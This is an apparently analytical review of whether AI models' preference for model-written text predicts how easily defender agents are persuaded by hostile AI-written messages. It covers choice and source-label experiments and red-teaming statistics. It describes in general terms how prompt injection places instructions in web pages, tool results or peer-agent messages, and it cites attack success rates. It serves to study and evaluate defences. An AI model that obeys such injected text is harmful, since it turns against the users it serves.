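# Does measured AI-AI bias predict how easily defender agents are persuaded by hostile AI?

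## The question, and what "predict" can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers first train it to continue passages from a very large body of writing, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. An AI agent is a language model given a job and the tools and permissions to do it, such as booking someone's travel or deciding whether a caller may change the email address on an account. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps state from one step to the next, makes and carries out plans, and changes things through software tools or messages to other agents. The tools can be web browsers, code interpreters, file systems or payment services.

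Most of what such an agent knows about its task reaches it as text, and much of that text can come from other models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day. An agent that reads the web for them encounters it too. Model-written text can also reach the agent through tool results, stored notes from earlier sessions, or messages from a peer agent, meaning another AI agent in the same system. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) describes agents that increasingly interact with one another at scale, often with little human oversight, while making decisions for people in health and finance.

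These texts do not all have equal authority over the agent. In a typical deployment, Chu explains, the developer's instructions rank above those of the operator (the company that runs the service), the operator's above the user's, and the user's above anything in the environment, such as a web page. A peer agent has whatever authority its role gives it. But the model receives all of this in one stream, usually with nothing to indicate how much to trust tool results, and in practice many agents treat the lowest-ranking source as if it had authority. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions from someone with no authority over the agent in material the agent will read. Adversarial persuasion is a broader term that covers any message by which a hostile party tries to make an agent believe or do what its users would not want.

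A defender agent is an AI agent that its developers train and instruct to serve its users, and that an adversary tries to turn against those users. The adversary can use a language model to write its messages to the agent. So it would be useful to know in advance which defenders model-written text would persuade, and AI-AI bias, a known quirk of language models, might help predict this.

### From shopping to security

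AI-AI bias is the tendency of language models to favour text written by language models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (*AI–AI bias*, 2025) found that models choosing between two descriptions of the same item picked the model-written one more often than human judges did. They worry mainly that this tendency would put people who write their own pitches at an economic disadvantage, but two of their remarks could apply more widely. They suggest that in some cases model prose has a halo effect, improving the reading model's disposition toward the content for no good reason. They also call the pattern a possible sign of broader irrationality or misalignment in the models' economic behaviour.

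If a certain way of writing makes a model favor a product more than it should, it might also make the model more likely to follow an instruction, and an attacker using a language model gets that way of writing without extra effort. The models that favor it most should then be the easiest to persuade. This idea is attractive partly because direct security testing takes so much work. The competition described in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI systems, needed more than 400 participants and 250,000 attack attempts to compare 13 models. A shopping test takes far less work, so it would be useful if it could replace direct testing.

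The models in the shopping test saw no author's name, so the test measures a prose effect, a change in response that comes from a model having written the text. A label effect comes from naming the source as a human or an AI while the text stays the same, and it may even be in the opposite direction. The University of Zurich's research summary *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that models told who wrote a text generally trust humans more than other AIs.

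### The two quantities

AI-AI bias is a difference between two rates. For a model *m*,

$$B_m = P_m - P_h$$

where $P_m$ is the share of pairs in which the model picks the option with the model-written text, and $P_h$ is the share in which human judges do so on the same pairs. When GPT-4 had written the product descriptions, for example, the models that Laurito and colleagues tested picked them 89% of the time on average and the human judges 36% of the time, a bias of 53 percentage points.

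The human rate is subtracted because the model-written description may simply be better, in which case choosing it is not bias. Laurito and colleagues take the human rate as a plausible upper limit on how much of the preference real quality could explain, and count only the excess as bias. Every model that judges the same pairs has the same $P_h$ subtracted from its score, so the difference in bias between two models is the difference between their raw rates, $P_m - P_n$. The human rate therefore affects whether a model counts as biased and by how much, but not which model is more biased.

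Vulnerability is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the targeted agent does what the attacker wanted:

$$V_m = \frac{\text{successful attempts against } m}{\text{all attempts against } m}$$

This number is no simpler than the other. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes a condition with no attack, because a model sometimes does what the attacker wants without being attacked, and that shouldn't count as a success. The rate also depends heavily on the attacks. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time against a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet; after specialists wrote new attacks for that model, the strongest of those worked 81% of the time. Repeated tries raise the rate too. On a set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate went from 57% with one try to 80% with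 25. A model's "vulnerability" therefore means the rate at which a given set of attacks succeeds against it in a given number of tries, and a comparison between models is meaningful only if both are the same for all of them.

Another difference is that researchers subtract a human baseline from bias but usually not from vulnerability. Doing so would mean sending the same hostile message to a human clerk and subtracting the rate at which the clerk falls for it.

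### Three claims under one word

"AI-AI bias predicts vulnerability" can mean at least three things:

- (a) AI-written attacks work better than human-written ones, on average.
- (b) Models with a larger measured bias are more vulnerable.
- (c) One mechanism causes both the bias and the vulnerability.

People slide from one to another without noticing, so here is an example with invented numbers. No real model has these scores.

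| Invented model | AI-AI bias | AI-written attacks succeed | Human-written attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 points | 2% | 1% |
| B | 30 points | 20% | 15% |
| C | 10 points | 12% | 9% |

Claim (a) holds here in every model. Claim (b) fails because model A has by far the largest bias but is also by far the safest. A buyer who used the shopping test to choose a defender would pick model C, and would face six times as many successful AI-written attacks as with model A.

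AI authorship doubles the success rate in model A and raises it by a third in models B and C. So the bias could track the proportional gain from AI authorship and still be useless for deciding which model to trust, because the success rate without AI authorship may depend on something else, such as better training against attacks. In percentage points, the gains are 1, 5 and 3, and the bias doesn't track them. A claim that bias predicts "the effect of AI authorship" therefore has to specify whether the effect is proportional or in percentage points.

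Claim (a) could also be true simply because models write better attacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems in experiments are often at least as effective as non-expert humans at persuading people. If a message is more persuasive to any reader, human or machine, its extra success against a defender agent is not evidence that the agent is especially susceptible to model prose.

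A correlation between bias and vulnerability would not establish claim (c). If models with less training after the initial language learning were both more biased and easier to attack, claim (b) would hold even if the two traits were otherwise unrelated. Claim (c) could also hold without (b), since a shared mechanism might add a little to every model's vulnerability while differences in training add or remove much more. That is one way to read the invented table. Testing (c) requires altering the supposed mechanism and checking whether both bias and vulnerability change.

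Only claim (b) is strictly about prediction. It concerns what psychologists call predictive validity, the degree to which a score on one test forecasts behaviour in another setting. This has to be measured, because plausible guesses about it can be wrong. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, put seven models under pressure from simulated users and found that a readiness to abandon correct answers did not predict violations of a customer-service policy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, found that some models could recognise a prompt injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection when carrying out a task. The two behaviours compared in each study are much more alike than shopping and security are.

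### Five premises

The inference from the choice experiments to claim (b) needs five premises:

1. The preference is real.
2. It extends from descriptions to requests and arguments.
3. It holds when complying harms the user.
4. It survives training and warnings.
5. It varies between models enough to rank them.

If any of them is false, this argument for (b) fails. Claim (b) might still be true by accident, as with the undertrained models above, but there would be no reason to expect it.

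For premise one to hold, the gap over human judges must not be an artefact of a few unusual judges or of the order in which the options appear, and it must exist in the models that people now deploy. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recomputed the results of Laurito and colleagues from their public data and put the gap on product descriptions at 26 to 59 points. (Żatuchin declares a business interest in a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.) The five models all date from 2024 or earlier. They shared a preference for model-written prose, with no detectable extra preference for their own text. This differs from self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above other text of similar quality. If the other premises held, an attacker could use one style against all of these models without finding out which one the defender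 runs on.

Premise two is a bigger assumption than it seems, because it requires a preference measured in one task to carry over to a different one. In a choice experiment, the user asks for a recommendation, and the model compares two texts and picks one. When an agent finds a hostile instruction on a web page, nobody has asked for it, there is usually nothing to compare it with, and the agent has to decide whether to act on it at all. A preference that appears when a model compares two descriptions may not affect that decision.

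Both descriptions in a pair refer to the same item, so the user loses little or nothing whichever one the model picks, and the preference may be no more than a tie-breaker. Suppose, for illustration, that model-written prose multiplies the odds of a favourable response by four. That would raise an otherwise indifferent model's choice rate from 50% to 80%, a large bias, but it would raise a one-in-a-thousand rate of complying with a harmful request to only about four in a thousand. Premise three requires the effect to be just as strong when the model has a good reason to refuse, and even then the increase in compliance may be small.

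Premise four concerns safety training and explicit distrust, which a shopping prompt hardly involves. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to give some sources' instructions priority over others'. Explicit distrust is an instruction telling the agent that a source may be hostile or compromised. Either could stop an agent from acting on a preference for model-written prose without removing the preference. But Chu points out that developers do safety training on single-turn exchanges, and considers it necessary but insufficient for agents that work over many steps. The preference could therefore still affect what those agents do.

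Premise five has two parts, one about vulnerability and one about bias. The vulnerability part looks sound. CAISI reports that models in the competition differed sharply in how many successful attacks participants found, and that these differences did not uniformly follow general capability. The bias part is shakier. On GPT-4's product descriptions, the five models' choice rates ranged from 77% to 95%, a spread of 18 points. Elsewhere in the same data, when Żatuchin set aside the items that a model had decided purely by listing order, individual rates moved by an average of 14.5 points and a maximum of 42.

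Psychology has a name for the underlying problem. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that "reliable" means one thing to experimenters and nearly the opposite to people who study individual differences. An experimenter's reliable effect is one that almost everyone shows to a similar degree. A reliable test of individuals is one that ranks them the same way each time, and its reliability is

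$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between individuals}}{\text{variance between individuals} + \text{error variance} + \text{variance between sessions}}$$

If the error stays the same, this fraction falls as the individuals become more alike. Premises one and five are therefore in tension. The more uniformly models prefer model-written prose, the more convincing that preference is as a general fact about them, but the less useful it is for distinguishing one model from another.

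Low reliability also makes real relationships look weaker. The observed correlation between two noisy scores is roughly the true correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho_B \rho_V}$, where $\rho_B$ and $\rho_V$ are the reliabilities of the bias and vulnerability scores. With invented reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.33. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of whether the same attacks work on different models, corrects for this by dividing by that square root, because with only 20 samples per estimate even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. A weak correlation between bias and vulnerability could mean that the two are barely related, or that one of the tests was too noisy to show a stronger relationship. Only repeated measurement of the same models can distinguish between these explanations.

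## Experiments in which models choose between human-written and AI-written text

The term "AI-AI bias" comes from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. They collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia, all written by humans. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote competing texts for these items. The same models then chose between the human and model texts when recommending a product to buy, a paper for a literature review or a film to purchase.

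The writing models received different source material for each dataset. For products, they received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, without the sales prose. For papers, they received the full paper without the abstract. For films, they received only the title and the year, so they had to rely on their training data for the plot, and the human and AI summaries of a film may have contained different facts.

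Each selector saw every pair twice, once in each order, and recommended one item in free text. A second query then extracted the choice. The researchers recorded answers with no clear choice as invalid and left them out of the rates. They also showed the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 13 human research assistants, six per dataset, who did not know which texts came from a model.

| Writer and dataset | Humans choosing the model text | Models choosing the model text | Gap in points |
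|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% | -1 |

The gap between how often models and humans chose the AI-written text ranges from 53 points to slightly below zero, although the same five models made the choices in every row. Most of the difference between products and papers comes from the human judges. With GPT-4 as the writer, the gap is 36 points smaller for papers than for products, because the models' rate is 11 points lower and the humans' rate is 25 points higher. With GPT-3.5, the gap is 26 points smaller, and 20 of those points come from the humans.

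A gap measured on products is therefore a poor guide to the gap for other kinds of text. Finding out how strongly these models favour model-written emails asking for account access would require measuring both the models' rate and the human rate on such emails. Comparing the models with one another doesn't require the human rate, but their average for GPT-4's texts also drops from 89% to 70% between products and films, and the five models may not all drop equally. Żatuchin found that the choice of writing model also moved selection rates, by 18 to 26 points within a dataset.

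### Position, length and quality

Models often choose an option because of its position in the list. Laurito and colleagues use the term "first-item bias" for the tendency to pick the first option. When GPT-4 had written the texts, Llama 3.1 picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. By contrast, Qwen2.5 picked the first paper abstract only 40% of the time.

Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from favouring either writer, but the habit can still hide a preference. Suppose that a model takes the first option regardless of content in 80% of cases, and that in the other 20% it picks the model-written text nine times out of ten. The model-written text comes first half the time, so the positional choices split evenly between the two writers:

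$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

The experimenter observes a rate of 58%, which looks close to indifference, but the rate without the positional habit could be as high as 90%. It could also be lower, because the model may be choosing by position in the cases where it has little preference between the texts, and then the 90% rate would not apply to those cases.

The habit of choosing by position pulls the observed rate towards 50%, which is fairly harmless when testing whether the preference exists but does more to distort a ranking of models. Suppose a second model decides only 10% of cases by position and picks the model-written text in 65% of the rest. Its observed rate is 63.5%, so it looks more biased than the model in the example above, though its preference is much weaker when it decides by content. Żatuchin found a similar effect in real data. Llama 3.1 decided 72% of the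 pairs containing its own product descriptions by position, against 26% of the pairs containing other models' descriptions. It chose its own text in 63% of all the pairs containing it, but in 83% of those it decided by content. The habit also varies between runs. GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice in one day and picked the first option 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

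Length is another possible confound. Without a limit, the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones, so Laurito and colleagues added a word limit that made the lengths roughly equal. They describe this step only for abstracts. Some evidence from search technology suggests that length is not the whole explanation. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examined neural retrievers, programs that score how well a document matches a query. Retrievers trained on examples of relevant documents mostly kept preferring model-written passages even when those passages were longer than the human ones, though the extra length put them at a disadvantage. Several retrievers that had little or no preference before this training acquired one from it. A retriever is much simpler than an agent, but the result shows that a preference for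 model-written text can arise from training that has nothing to do with who wrote a text.

The human judges serve as a control for text quality. Six judges per dataset is a small sample for this, and Laurito and colleagues call their human test preliminary. If the six judged equal numbers of pairs, one judge whose rate was 60 points away from a typical person's would shift the average by 10 points, nearly enough to close the gap for GPT-4's film summaries. The product gap is much less vulnerable to this kind of error. In an advertising experiment, *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people gave 51% of their clicks to model-written ads, compared with human preference rates of 29% and 36% for model-written text in the product test. With 51% as the baseline, the gap for GPT-4's product descriptions would still be 38 points.

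For abstracts, the gap would probably also have remained with different readers. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose human-written abstracts edited by a model 45% of the time, and purely human and purely model-written abstracts 27–28% of the time each. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), which compared whole papers, model reviewers scored model-written papers higher, but human readers judged the human paper better in 57% of cases and the model's in 33%. The human readers judged only 15 pairs, which the researchers picked because their model scores differed most, so the result probably overstates the usual disagreement between models and humans.

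### Style, quality and authorship

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the experiment, praised the work but questioned what it measured. No text carried an author's name, so the models may have responded to surface regularities of style without recognising AI authorship. The human texts may have been less polished than the models', especially if amateurs wrote them. If developers train models to imitate effective communication, a preference for such writing might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

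Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that experts typically wrote the product descriptions and abstracts, since sellers often hire professionals and scientists put a lot of effort into abstracts. Volunteers wrote the film summaries on Wikipedia, but other sites often display Wikipedia's text. The researchers had recruited human judges because models might simply prefer good communication. In their view, saying that models communicate with AI agents more effectively than humans do restates the risk that worried them.

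They concede that the models may be reacting to a characteristic AI style, and that a halo effect may carry their favourable reaction to a description over to the product. They still consider this a defect in reasoning, because the style of a description is not evidence that the product is better.

Yu's point about efficiency matters less for security than for fairness. An attacker would use prose that works especially well on models whether or not the models have a defensible reason for liking it. It matters more whether models are responding to style or to authorship. If style alone produces the preference, human attackers can benefit by having a model polish their messages. If the preference depends on recognising AI authorship, it should change as models get better at recognition, and they have improved. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a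 human or an AI had written a document's prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 now reaches 94%.

So the style explanation fits the models of 2024 better, though a model might respond to a cue that it cannot report. For current models, the prose itself may reveal that an AI wrote a text almost as well as a label would. If models trust a text less when told that an AI wrote it, as the University of Zurich's research suggests, recognising AI prose could weaken or even reverse their earlier preference for it. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason not to assume that scores from 2024 still apply.

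### Changing only the author of a résumé summary

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested the preference on job applications. They took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were widely used, removed the short summary at the top of each, and had a model write a new summary of 30 to 80 words from the rest. They then showed an evaluating model each candidate's original summary and the one it had written, in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger one.

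Eight of the nine evaluators preferred their own summaries. The larger models still showed a bias of 67% to 82% after statistical controls for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Xu and colleagues calculate bias by subtracting the rate at which the evaluator picks the human summary from the rate at which it picks its own, so a bias of 82% means that it picks its own 91% of the time and the human's 9%. These figures are not comparable with the gaps in the table above, because Xu and colleagues don't subtract the rate at which human judges would choose the model's summary.

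Differences in applicants' qualifications cannot explain the result, because the researchers decided who wrote the summary and kept the candidate's record fixed. Their statistical controls also separate authorship from measurable features of the writing more fully than those in the product experiment. In a second check, 18 human annotators compared summaries without knowing who wrote them. The three evaluator models in this check consistently chose their own summaries, even where annotators preferred the human-written ones. Each comparison had only three annotators, so this human baseline is no more reliable than the one for products.

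The two summaries also sometimes contain different information. In an example from the study, the human summary mentions a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service, while GPT-4o's lists two languages, a degree and several past jobs. An evaluator given only the summaries has good reason to prefer the second. Xu and colleagues therefore ran another version, in which the models polished the human summary without changing the experience it described. The bias was generally smaller, but most evaluators still had it.

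They also simulated the effect on hiring in 24 occupations. The evaluator chose four candidates for interview from each pool of ten résumés. Five résumés had human-written summaries, and the other five described the same candidates with summaries written by the evaluator. Candidates with the evaluator's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, depending on the occupation.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as self-preference, but a general preference for model-written text would produce the same result when an evaluator compares its own text with a human's. In their comparisons between models, GPT-4o was 39 points more likely to pick DeepSeek-V3's summaries than its own, which suggests that a general preference explains at least part of the result. This fits Żatuchin's estimate that, in the product, paper and film data, a selector's extra preference for its own text averaged about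 2 points and was probably no higher than 4.

Instructing evaluators not to consider whether a human or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%, DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 60%, and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Llama went from being nearly as biased as GPT-4o to being by far the least biased of the three. A ranking of models by AI-AI bias could therefore depend on one line of the prompt, and a company's prompt for its defender agent will rarely match the one in the experiment.

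### Newer models

The selectors in both experiments are old. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were leading models in 2024, and those in the product experiment are no newer. Nobody seems to have repeated the original design, which included human judges, with the leading models of 2026. The closest experiments give mixed results.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) placed shopping agents in a mock online store, where each had to pick one of eight products to meet a user's requirements. According to MediaCat UK's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds*, the models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and replacing a human-written description with an AI-written one raised a product's market share by an average of 2.69%. The change usually made little difference, although one toilet paper listing gained more than 15%. In the original product test, both options were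 the same product and differed only in their descriptions. The shopping agents were comparing different products against a list of requirements, which gave them better reasons to choose one and probably explains much of the drop in the preference for AI-written text.

A hiring experiment on newer models shows the same kind of dilution. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, and nine models score them. There were no human-written letters, so the experiment can't measure AI-AI bias, but it shows how much the choice of writing model affects the scores given by evaluators such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writing model had an average advantage of 0.45 points on a scale from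 1 to 10. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. Small advantages can still decide close cases. In the worst pairing of writing models, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost out to weaker ones because of the model they had used.

The CV also changed which evaluators were most sensitive to authorship. Pagan and colleagues ranked the writing models by each evaluator's scores, measured how far each writer's average rank was from the middle, and added up the distances. With letters alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased evaluator, at 11.2. With the CV added, it became the most neutral, at 6.3, while DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 10.7 to 14.9 and became the most biased. This weakens the case for using a choice test to rank defenders, because adding one document to the same hiring task moved a model from one end of the ranking to the other, and going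 from hiring to security is a far bigger change.

Models' preference for AI-written text can disappear when the competing human text is very good. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles, alongside versions written by GPT-4. Judges picked the passage that better matched a named style. Haverals and Martin randomly assigned 556 people to three conditions. In the one without author labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time and 13 models chose it 49.4% of the time, about 6 points less often. Even a third of 556 people is a far larger sample than the original experiment's. But the judges were assessing style directly and the human author was a master of it, so the result does not contradict the finding on product listings.

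*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for other fiction. Human readers found human and model stories largely indistinguishable in quality, while a model judge gave every model-written story a perfect score on several measures, including originality. Neither the readers nor the model knew who had written the stories.

Model judges' preferences also seem to depend on which quality they assess. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models. Human raters preferred the human summaries, and model judges chose them in 70% to 95% of comparisons. The model judges found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source. The difference was smaller on coherence and conciseness, where several models' summaries did as well as the human ones or slightly better. Models can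 therefore prefer human text when they judge its content, and they seem to favor model text mostly for its form.

However, the wording of a description can sometimes override its content. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose between software tools from short descriptions, and all five models in its first experiment favoured sales copy over a neutral description. When a description combined praise with a numeric limit written out in prose, the praise drew agents towards tools that could not do the job. This effect comes from sales language, which humans can also write, but it is one of the few cases where attractive wording led a model to a plainly wrong choice. First-item bias also persists in some models. With identical descriptions, two small OpenAI models from the GPT-5.4 series picked the first tool about 72 points more often than the second, while Claude leaned towards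 the second.

On this evidence, the style of a text still influences some models from 2025 and 2026. No study has shown that these models generally prefer model-written prose by as much as the 53 points found for product descriptions, and the effect tends to shrink when they can judge by something other than prose.

### What a forced choice leaves out

None of these experiments tests the selector against an adversary. The product descriptions came from models that were given ordinary instructions to describe a product. Nobody revised them after a failed attempt or tailored them to a particular selector's weaknesses, as an attacker would. The measured bias therefore reflects the effect of models' default prose, and a determined attacker has many other techniques.

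The texts also contain no requests, and a wrong choice usually does the user little or no harm. A hiring decision can be unfair to an applicant, but no option requires the evaluator to betray the employer. The agents that picked unsuitable tools failed their users, but they did so by doing a legitimate task badly.

Finally, the experiment does not count a model's refusal to choose. Human judges in the original experiment could say that they had no preference, but when a model made no clear choice, the researchers marked the result invalid and excluded it from the model's rate. GPT-3.5 made no clear choice in 108 to 142 of the 500 trials for each writing model's film summaries. These were probably unclear answers more often than deliberate refusals, but the calculation excludes both. A security test has to include refusals in the denominator, because an agent that declines to act on a hostile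 message has responded correctly.

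## Experiments in which only the stated source of a message changes

Unlike the product descriptions in the choice experiments, messages to a working agent usually come with some sign of their source. An email has a sender, a tool result has the name of the tool, and a peer agent's message has that agent's name. Label experiments measure what this information does. Their results can't be worked out from those of prose experiments such as the product test, because the writer and the stated source can vary independently:

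| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a human** | A person signs their own email | A person poses as an AI assistant |
| **Written by an AI** | An AI poses as a person | An AI agent gives its own name |

Let $R_{wl}$ be the rate at which a model accepts text by writer $w$ under label $l$, where each can be human (H) or AI (A). The prose effect is the difference in acceptance when only the writer changes, such as $R_{AH} - R_{HH}$. The label effect is the difference when only the label changes, such as $R_{AA} - R_{AH}$. The product experiment used only unlabelled text, which is a third label condition. An attacker who writes with a language model always has $w = A$ but can choose the label or omit it.

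### Varying the writer and the label together

Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested all four combinations of actual and stated writer. They gave three models a question and a set of search results, only one of which contained the answer, and asked for an answer with citations. Some documents were human originals and others were rewrites by Llama 3, which was told not to add or remove information. The documents without the answer always had the opposite writer and label from the one with it. The table shows the share of Llama 3's citations that pointed to the right document on one of the two question sets.

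| Document with the answer | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a human** | 59.9% | 44.8% |
| **Written by an AI** | 57.2% | 45.4% |

Changing the label moved this figure by 12 to 15 points, compared with less than 3 points for changing the writer. For GPT-4, the label moved it by about 6 points and the writer by less than 1. Abolghasemi and colleagues offer the preference for human labels as a competing hypothesis to earlier findings that models prefer AI content. But that preference can't explain the result of the product experiment, which had no labels. The table also doesn't rule out an effect of prose, because a close paraphrase changes the prose only a little.

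The writers differed much more in the literary experiment by Haverals and Martin, which compared passages by GPT-4 and Queneau. Without labels, the models' choices split almost evenly between the two. With correct labels, GPT-4's share fell to 29.8%, and with the labels swapped, so that its passages were labeled as human, it rose to 64.1%. Swapping the labels raised GPT-4's share among human judges from 47.8% to 61.5%, so the effect on the models was about two and a half times the effect on people. Calling the AI author "award-winning" made no real difference.

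Their second experiment had 14 models write passages and judge one another's against Queneau's. Without labels, the judges picked the AI passage 54.5% of the time; with correct labels, 39.9%; with swapped labels, 65.7%. So the same models slightly favoured AI prose and marked it down once they knew where it came from. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, allow a rough separation of the two effects:

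$$\ln\frac{0.399}{0.601} = -0.41 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.657}{0.343} = 0.65$$

The midpoint is a log-odds of 0.12, or a choice rate of 53%, close to the unlabelled 54.5%. The labels moved the log-odds by 0.53 in either direction from there. The prose multiplied the odds of choosing the AI passage by about 1.1, and the labels multiplied or divided them by about 1.7. This pattern would be expected if the label's effect were added to an unchanged preference.

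Every labelled pair had one human label and one AI label, so the result could come from a penalty for AI, a bonus for humans, or both. No people judged the passages in the second experiment, so 54.5% is a raw preference rather than a measure of AI-AI bias.

### How small the effect is on ratings

The effect nearly disappears when a model rates one text at a time. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the sovereignty of Taiwan. The same four models rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The statement had no stated source in one condition, and in the others it was attributed to "a person", a person of a given nationality, an unnamed language model or one of the four models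 by name.

Attributing a statement to a language model changed average agreement, compared with no source, by these amounts:

| Rating model | Change under an AI label |
|---|---|
| Mistral | −0.85% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53% |
| Grok 2 | −0.34% |
| o3-mini | +0.6% |

All four changes are statistically significant, but with 4,800 ratings per condition almost any difference would be. Average agreement without a source was above 90%, so a shift of less than one point hardly matters in practice. The three models that marked down AI sources also marked down "a person" slightly, so the gap between the two labels is even smaller. For o3-mini it was 0.07 points. According to the University of Zurich's summary of this work, models generally trust humans more than other AIs. This is the right direction for most of the models, but a reader could easily imagine a much larger effect.

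Some labels did have a large effect in the same experiment. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18% overall and by about 24% on international politics. It rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwanese sovereignty at 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese speaker would be expected to hold the opposite view. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models were checking whether the message fitted its supposed author. If so, whether an attacker claims to be human or AI may matter less than whether the claimed source would plausibly send the message.

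Current models also show small effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to give 90 AI-written texts a mark out of ten for their writing, changing only whether the filename named a person or an AI model. Texts scored 0.11 to 0.13 points lower with an AI name than with a human name. On four documents that Popov wrote, Sonnet instead scored AI-labelled files 0.12 points higher, though that comparison included files with no name in the filename.

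Averages this small can hide larger effects on single documents. Sonnet's marks for one of Popov's own texts differed by up to 0.85 points between filenames, and less than a fifth of the label-related variation in its marks was consistent from one text to another. The effect also depended on how Claude received the text. In a side test on one text, a filename containing "Claude" raised Claude's mark by about 0.7 points when the text was part of the prompt, made no difference in another software setup, and lowered the mark by about 0.3 when Claude opened the text as a file. An agent that reads web pages, files and messages through different tools may not respond consistently to an AI label.

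Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found no clear label effect on models in a task with better-defined answers. They asked 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People gave fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 under a human label and 2.53 under an AI label. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

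That seems to conflict with one exercise in Haverals and Martin, a passage that must avoid the letter "e". GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times, yet models chose it in 64% of trials when it had a human label, compared with 29% when it had an AI label. Language models are known to be bad at checking individual letters, so they may have relied on the label because they could not check the text reliably. This is a guess from a few dozen trials, but it fits the rest of the evidence, in which labels matter most when the model has little other information.

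The form of the question explains more of the gap between the 34-point effect in one experiment and the effect of less than one point in another. A label that shifts a text's rating by a tenth of a mark can decide a choice between two texts of nearly equal merit, and many such choices add up to a large swing. The same label would not make the model choose a text it had rated two marks lower.

### Experts, friends and other models

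Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions with an added sentence that reported only how others had answered, for example that nine domain experts had all said no. The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The questions came from three sets, 300 from each, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. The supposed respondents were friends, experts or other language models, in groups of one, three, five or nine. Their unanimous answer was randomly set to be right half the time, so it carried no information about the correct answer.

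The figures below show how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine respondents had all given it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Without advice, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. Wrong advice attributed to nine language models raised the error rate by roughly 5 points, and wrong advice attributed to nine experts raised it by about 25. Attributing the advice to nine friends had about the same effect as attributing it to nine language models, with differences of no more than 2 points either way.

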